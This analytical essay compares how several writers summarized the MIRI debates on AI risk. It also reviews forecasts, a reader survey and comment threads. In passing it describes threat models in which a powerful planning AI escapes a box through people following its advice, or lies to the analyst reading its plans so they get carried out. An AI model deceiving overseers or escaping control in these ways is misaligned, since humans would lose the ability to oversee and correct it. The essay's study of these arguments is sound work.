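Shah defended the word "plausible" by citing the log, in which Yudkowsky had called something "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles". But Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that designs nanomachines without ever learning enough to understand the humans around it, and he considered alignment research more dangerous than that. His objection removed a real error, because Shah had applied a small concession about one task to a harder one.

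Shah's deletion about an AI that only states plans is harder to defend. In the second talk, Yudkowsky said that Ngo's hypothetical planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", which Shah fairly reported as a small improvement. In his email, Yudkowsky denied that the improvement was significant if people meant to use the plans to save the world, and Shah dropped the concession. The published summary may be closer to what Yudkowsky wanted to say in November, but it is further from what he told Ngo in September. Alexander prints the September wording, so his readers get a more complete record on this point.

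One disputed phrase also remained after checking. Yudkowsky told Shah that constraining an AI's goals was "not my ontology", meaning he doesn't divide up the problem that way. Shah asked whether he should change his sentence saying that training doesn't constrain the goals of an AI's plans, but it is still in the published version.

#### Speaking for the other side

Yudkowsky called the first point in Shah's summary of Ngo's argument "just not plausible". Ngo asked whether he meant the argument itself or how Shah had summarized it. Yudkowsky said he meant the argument, and that he wouldn't have presumed to judge on Ngo's behalf whether the summary was accurate.

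Yudkowsky was less careful elsewhere. The same log opens with a public exchange in which he explains why Ngo kept asking what Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism had predicted. He thought Ngo had been "raised to believe" that a powerful theory must make bold predictions, as Newton's theory of gravity did about Neptune. In his view, consequentialism is more like calculus, a tool for organizing what people know, and nobody expects calculus alone to predict how the planets move.

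Ngo objected to this account of his motives. He wanted predictions because they help distinguish a clear concept from a suggestive metaphor. When someone tells him that an event confirms the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, he can't tell whether the theory is definite enough to predict anything, and he had the same trouble with consequentialism. He asked Yudkowsky to assume that he was "at least making a more interesting error than that". Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Ngo in September, that a summarizer had explained away a disagreement by guessing at the other person's psychology.

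#### What fits into 500 words

Shah's published summary of the debate is a little over 500 words long, about a ninth of the length of Alexander's January post. He gives Yudkowsky more than twice as much space as Ngo, which is close to the balance of the live chat. Yet he lists five separate points for Ngo:

- AIs that aren't dangerous enough to destroy the world might do useful work such as alignment research.
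- A general AI could state plans without carrying them out.
- Developers could build constraints into an AI's reasoning.
- An AI's primary aim could be to produce plans with certain properties, such as deferring to its user.
- People might coordinate to avoid using the riskiest systems.

Alexander discusses only the second of these at length. Lack of space therefore can't explain why his readers see so little of Ngo's case. But Shah's list omits Ngo's reasons for expecting useful research to come before dangerous power-seeking, and it uses terms like "convergent instrumental subgoals" that Alexander would have had to explain.

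Shah puts his own opinion in a separate section. He agrees that consequentialist reasoning is frightening and that developers will build AIs capable of it, but he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons. The first is that imperfect safety measures may work for long enough. For example, if people carry out an AI's plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. An AI might enable a pivotal act before it can make plans that complicated. Shah also thinks an AI's goals could turn out good enough without much alignment effort, and he expects some coordination to avoid the worst risks. He wished the debate had spent more time on whether a harmless AI could do better alignment research than people.

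In the same issue, Shah summarized the *Takeoff Speeds* log. He thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were mostly talking past each other, so he listed the ideas behind each view and left out their replies. His summary therefore avoids the confusion over dates in Alexander's April post, but it doesn't tell readers what either man conceded. It also omits recursive self-improvement, which Alexander discusses in a long section.

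Shah explains more clearly than Alexander how Christiano makes forecasts. Christiano uses past data to estimate how much progress a given amount of effort produces, then looks at how much effort people are making. In 2021, semiconductors received more effort than machine translation, which received more than coding assistants, so he expected progress to be smoothest in semiconductors and least smooth in coding assistants. Shah believed all the ideas on both lists to some extent and wasn't sure that either man would strongly reject any of them. He assumed their real disagreement lay in claims they hadn't yet stated.

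### MIRI's abstracts

MIRI's index for the series describes each log in a few bullet points. The entry for the first log says that Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss pivotal acts, gives Yudkowsky's argument that aligning an AI capable of such an act is hard, and quotes Soares's laser analogy, which takes up more than half of the entry. It omits Ngo's position, so it is more one-sided than Alexander's post. The entry for the second log has one sentence on Ngo's skepticism about consequentialism, and the entry for his September document briefly describes his case.

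The entry for the *Takeoff Speeds* log is also worse than Alexander's account in one respect. It attributes to Christiano the claim that people "already essentially have AGI tech", such as GPT-3, and only need to scale it up with more computing power. Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which Alexander states correctly, doesn't require this, because world output could double in four years through methods that nobody had invented in 2021.

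These are index entries, and readers can follow the links to the logs. But the index shows that a summarizer who works closely with one debater isn't necessarily fair to the other.

### A distillation inspired by Alexander

In 2022, an entrant in a UC Berkeley competition for clear explanations of AI safety research summarized the group conversation on technology forecasting. The entrant had found the debates through Alexander's April post, admired its clarity, and wanted to do something similar for a log that Alexander hadn't covered in detail.

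The entry includes two arguments that Alexander left out. One is Yudkowsky's claim that Christiano's view leaves no room for secrets in Peter Thiel's sense. The entrant treats this cautiously, because the description of Christiano's view is Yudkowsky's and Christiano said he hadn't read much of Thiel. The entry then gives Christiano's own position, that new technology usually takes a lot of work and bigger rewards usually attract more people.

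The other is Bensinger's argument that what people find impressive has no effect on physics. He said that people trying to estimate the impact of the first nuclear weapon should have studied nuclear physics and spent little or no time on the first steam engine. Shah replied that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which was a good reason to expect a jump, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI.

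The entrant also cited outside evidence, a study in which Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten large, clear jumps. They had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures don't show how common jumps are. A commenter on the log tried to correct for this and estimated that 24% of technologies have one. Shah argued for a much lower figure for AI, perhaps 5%, partly because the field was already 60 years old and the disputed claim was about a jump near human level, not at any point.

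The entrant relied on Alexander for the background. The entry reuses, with credit, his example of a company without a sales department. It also divides the disagreements into contingent and fundamental ones, a distinction that came from Alexander, not Yudkowsky. A second summarizer can easily pass on an interpretation like this as if it were part of the debate.

### One claim in four versions

Yudkowsky argues that any plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous by default. Alexander, Shah, Soares and MIRI all explain this argument, but they attribute the danger to different things.

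| Summarizer | Where the danger comes from | How likely it is | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | An AI that only answers questions turns into an agent | It can happen "accidentally" | GPT-∞ |
| Alignment Newsletter (Shah) | Training selects for ability but leaves the AI's goals open | To be expected by default | None |
| Soares | A plan that works can get back on course, whatever its target | To be expected unless a designer knows how to prevent it | A start-up and a laser |
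| MIRI | A powerful non-human process searches for paths to an outcome | "very dangerous as a strong default" | A laser |

Alexander's wording is the furthest from Yudkowsky's. An accident might not happen, whereas Yudkowsky expects the danger unless someone does difficult work to remove it. He also doesn't think an AI has to turn into anything to be dangerous. When Shah's draft mentioned the absence of an "agent", Yudkowsky said he would never put his view that way and would try to avoid the word if someone got stuck on it. Alexander's post does reprint the passage in which Yudkowsky blames "the structure of planning", so a careful reader can find the original claim there.

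The other three also differ. Soares says the plan itself is frightening, however someone came by it, while in MIRI's abstract the frightening thing is the process that searches for plans. Yudkowsky had told Ngo both, and also that a search is dangerous simply because it is strong and effective. Of the four, only Shah explains in a sentence or two why training wouldn't produce a safe planner anyway, and he uses the phrase about goals that Yudkowsky disliked.

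The participants' corrections made Shah's summary more accurate, especially about Ngo. Both Shah and Alexander also said where arguments failed to persuade them. Alexander gave up the comparison with apes and admitted that the reactor confused him. Shah disagreed openly with Yudkowsky but kept his opinion separate from the summary, so Yudkowsky could correct the summary without controlling the criticism.

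Alexander's summary has the advantage of concrete examples, which Yudkowsky might have appreciated. A few hours after commenting on Shah's draft, Yudkowsky complained that optimists about AI describe their proposals too abstractly. He said they picture a helpful AI designing protein factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Shah's checked summary contains no example of a powerful plan or of how one would kill anybody. Alexander's includes melted GPUs, a request for an alignment paper and a machine that predicts a malevolent agent's next move. He gets some of the details wrong, but the examples give readers something specific to argue with.

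The comparison can't show which version explains the claim best, because they were written for different readers. Soares wrote for two experts who had just spent hours on the subject, Shah for people who follow AI safety research, and MIRI for people choosing which log to open. Alexander had to start from the beginning and had the space to do so. A better test would be to give similar readers one version each and ask them how Yudkowsky would respond to a proposal that none of the four had discussed.

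## What readers took from the posts

Nobody seems to have tested what readers took from the posts. The evidence consists of a forecast, a small survey, and what people wrote in comments and later summaries. Alexander reports the forecast and the survey at the end of the April post, but both predate it and measure reactions to the original debate, so they can't show how his version affected anyone.

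### The forecast

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probabilities for future events into a single forecast. Its question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) opened a month after Christiano published his essay and uses his doubling criterion almost word for word. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69% in April 2022. If Alexander means percentage points, it had been about 73%.

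Alexander thinks Yudkowsky won some people over, but if so, they didn't move far. In the comments on the debate, someone trying to state Yudkowsky's view put the chance far below 30%, because so many things would have to happen in the right order. Developers would have to build AI that can transform the economy before anyone builds AI that ends the world, and the economically useful AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years. Companies would then have to choose to use it widely, and regulators would have to let them. The reply was "Affirmed." Even a move from 73% to 30% would be 43 points, and the forecasters moved less than a tenth of that.

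It is also hard to tell what the percentage measures. Metaculus plans to settle the question on 1 January 2050. In September 2025 the forecast was 57%, but forecasters on a related question gave a 43% chance that world output would double within any four-year period before 2050. The first number shouldn't be higher than the second, because a four-year doubling can't come first unless it happens. Forecasters may expect the site to cancel the question if neither doubling has happened by 2050, in which case 57% is the chance of a slow takeoff *given* that there is a takeoff. Or the two groups may disagree, since 222 people answered one question and 92 the other.

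The drop from 69% to 57% is three times the one Alexander reported. By his reasoning, it would be a bigger win for Yudkowsky, but AI changed so much in those years that the drop can hardly be attributed to the debate.

The April post may have influenced a Metaculus question. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) opened on 7 April, the month the post came out, and covers the second part of Christiano's prediction, which Alexander quotes. But whoever wrote the question could have found the prediction in Christiano's essay instead. By September 2025, 45 people had answered the question, and their combined forecast was 61%.

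### Thirty-five answers

Rafael Harth ran his survey in the comments under the *Takeoff Speeds* log. He wanted to know how far the log had changed people's minds, which might help show whether such discussions were worth having. He asked readers to place their views before and after reading on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). He got 35 responses.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
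| Median | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 6.06 | 0.86 |

Readers shifted towards Yudkowsky, but by less than Alexander's "from a 5 to a 7" suggests. Those figures are medians, and he doesn't report the mean, which rose by less than one point, from about 5.2 to 6.1. With 35 answers, the median is the 18th in order, so it can rise by two points even if many people don't change their answers.

The people who answered were also unusual. One commenter wondered what sort of reader finishes the third post in the series, looks through the comments and clicks on a link. Another didn't see why anyone would have moved towards Christiano, who had made almost no arguments and, once he joined the chat, was mostly describing his beliefs in order to find a bet. A third said people predictably move towards whatever a book argues for, because they don't allow for the arguments they haven't heard.

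This makes it risky to apply the result to Alexander's readers, even as a guess. Alexander's April post quotes Christiano's essay at length, so it includes much more of Christiano's argument than the live chat did. People who read only the post might have changed their views less, or in the other direction.

A nine-point scale also misses some of what people learned. One commenter thought a careful reader could move towards Yudkowsky on the arguments but away from him overall, because they had expected him to make a stronger case. Another thought he was avoiding bets and making his theory impossible to disprove, but had already suspected this and so barely moved. An anonymous respondent found the log "incredibly confusing" and didn't change position because they couldn't tell what Yudkowsky's model was or how it differed from Christiano's. The results don't distinguish this person from someone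 who understood everything and was unmoved.

Another respondent saw more agreement about what to do than about probabilities. Alexander closes the April post on a similar note, with a comment from Raemon, a commenter on the original debate. Raemon thinks some people use Christiano's view as an excuse to believe in a rosier world, but finds a gradual takeoff potentially *more* frightening, because the situation might change before anyone could carry out a planned pivotal act, and "dumb, boring" AI systems might kill everyone before the self-improving kind arrived. The post ends with Raemon's advice to prepare for either scenario.

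### What the January commenters argued about

The comments on the January post are better evidence, because the commenters were responding to Alexander. The sample here is about 70 comments, taken in page order and sorted by subject. Nearly all of them are replies to other readers. The numbers are approximate.

| Subject | Comments |
|---|---|
| Whether a computer can think, feel or plan as a brain does | 42 |
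| Whether superhuman AI is possible or worth worrying about | 9 |
| Whether people could keep an AI in a box | 8 |
| Rewards, self-preservation and power-seeking | 4 |
| The line between tools and agents, or why patched designs fail | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

Most of the sampled comments belong to one long argument about whether a computer could be an agent. The argument covered brain simulation, the speed of light, and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. One commenter eventually objected that none of this mattered to the risk, because a computer doesn't have to feel anger to act in ways that harm people.

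The pattern holds even without the one busy thread, which could make doubts look more common than they are, since many of the replies defend the premises against them. Alexander had listed the arrival of superintelligence among the assumptions both men accepted, and he treated boxing as a problem Yudkowsky had already written about at length. About 17 comments reopen one of these questions, while only two deal directly with the distinction between tools and agents or with Yudkowsky's complaint about patched designs.

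The discussion of boxes did lead some readers to part of the planner argument. One person first proposed a team of disciplined guards, with a second team, forbidden to talk to the AI, ready to shoot any guard who showed signs of letting it out. Another thought people could look inside the AI to see what it was doing. Then someone pointed out that following an AI's advice already lets it out of the box, because the danger lies in its influence on the world. Another reader added that people would build the AI to cure cancer or get ahead of a rival, and would gain nothing from it unless they carried out its complicated instructions. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Ngo, using the example of a person retyping a DNA sequence into an email.

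One commenter also questioned Alexander's main distinction, between tools and agents. The commenter wrote that reinforcement learning means finding a path through possible states that gives the best score, so anyone could redescribe a tool as an agent and vice versa, and ended by asking, "What am I missing?" The commenter was probably missing very little, having reached Yudkowsky's own objection despite the post's terminology.

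Nobody in the sample mentions Ngo or takes up his idea of a planner that considers only imaginary situations, although Alexander gives it more quoted text than anything else. Readers may have understood it anyway, since people who follow an argument and accept it often have nothing to add, whereas almost anyone can have an opinion on whether a computer could be angry. Still, newcomers to a condensed debate seem to respond to its premises first. Experts can grant a premise for the sake of argument, but many of Alexander's readers hadn't made up their minds about these and wanted to argue about them. He gave the premises a few paragraphs and a link to an older article, which was clearly not enough for this audience.

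### Complaints about the logs

Readers of the first log often couldn't tell what Yudkowsky was saying. One went through several exchanges in which Ngo restated Yudkowsky's argument and asked whether he had it right, and Yudkowsky gave a new formulation without agreeing or disagreeing. The reader wanted Yudkowsky to start with a "yes" or "no", and to define "pivotal act" if he was going to keep using the term. This reader, who admitted to not finishing the log, also advised Yudkowsky to learn to communicate from his younger self and from Scott Alexander.

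The January post addresses some of these complaints. Before it gets to the planner, it explains why anyone would want a pivotal act. It also gives an example and says early on that Ngo thinks there may be an easy way to carry one out, while Yudkowsky thinks there isn't.

Another reader preferred Yudkowsky's way of answering. Ngo's question used the word "agentic", whose meaning was unclear, so a plain "yes" might have committed Yudkowsky to something he didn't believe. When he restates his claim instead, it is also easier to see whether he has misunderstood the question. A summarizer who replaces such answers with a clear position therefore loses some information, even if most readers are grateful.

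The reader who had complained then said that the most dangerous thing about an AGI seemed to be that it would want its plans carried out and might lie to the analyst reading them to make that more likely. So someone can read at least some of Yudkowsky's own words and still think the danger lies in an extra drive to act. Alexander's categories encourage this idea, but he didn't introduce it.

### Summaries of the summary

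The student competition entrant who summarized the later log on technology forecasting found the MIRI conversations "a bit hard to decipher", partly because they were unfiltered and partly because the participants tended to talk past each other. The entrant called Alexander's April post "incredibly clear and informative", strongly recommended reading it first, and said that anyone who already had could skip the entry's own account of the two positions.

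This is good evidence that the post helped a reader who went on to work through a difficult log, but weak evidence that the post was accurate, because someone who learned the positions from Alexander would have trouble noticing where he changed them. The entrant is also self-selected, since readers whom the post confused or misled had less reason to enter a competition for explaining things.

This process can also obscure which claims were Alexander's guesses. The entry uses Codex to illustrate Christiano's reply about self-improvement, but omits that Alexander had used this example when guessing what Christiano would say.

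An online bibliography gives each post a one-paragraph abstract. The abstract for the April Astral Codex Ten post credits the post's analysis to "the authors", although Alexander wrote it alone, so someone who reads only the abstract could take his judgments for joint conclusions of the debaters. The abstract for Alexander's January post is labeled as AI-generated. According to that abstract, Yudkowsky argues that the distinction between tools and agents is blurring as AIs grow more sophisticated. The terms "tool" and "agent" are Alexander's, and Yudkowsky's point was that the difference had never been deep. The abstract also includes a worry about "accidentally" creating a malevolent AI, which comes more from GPT-∞ than from anything Yudkowsky told Ngo. But it is closer to the log than Alexander's post is in presenting the cat as a parallel to AI.
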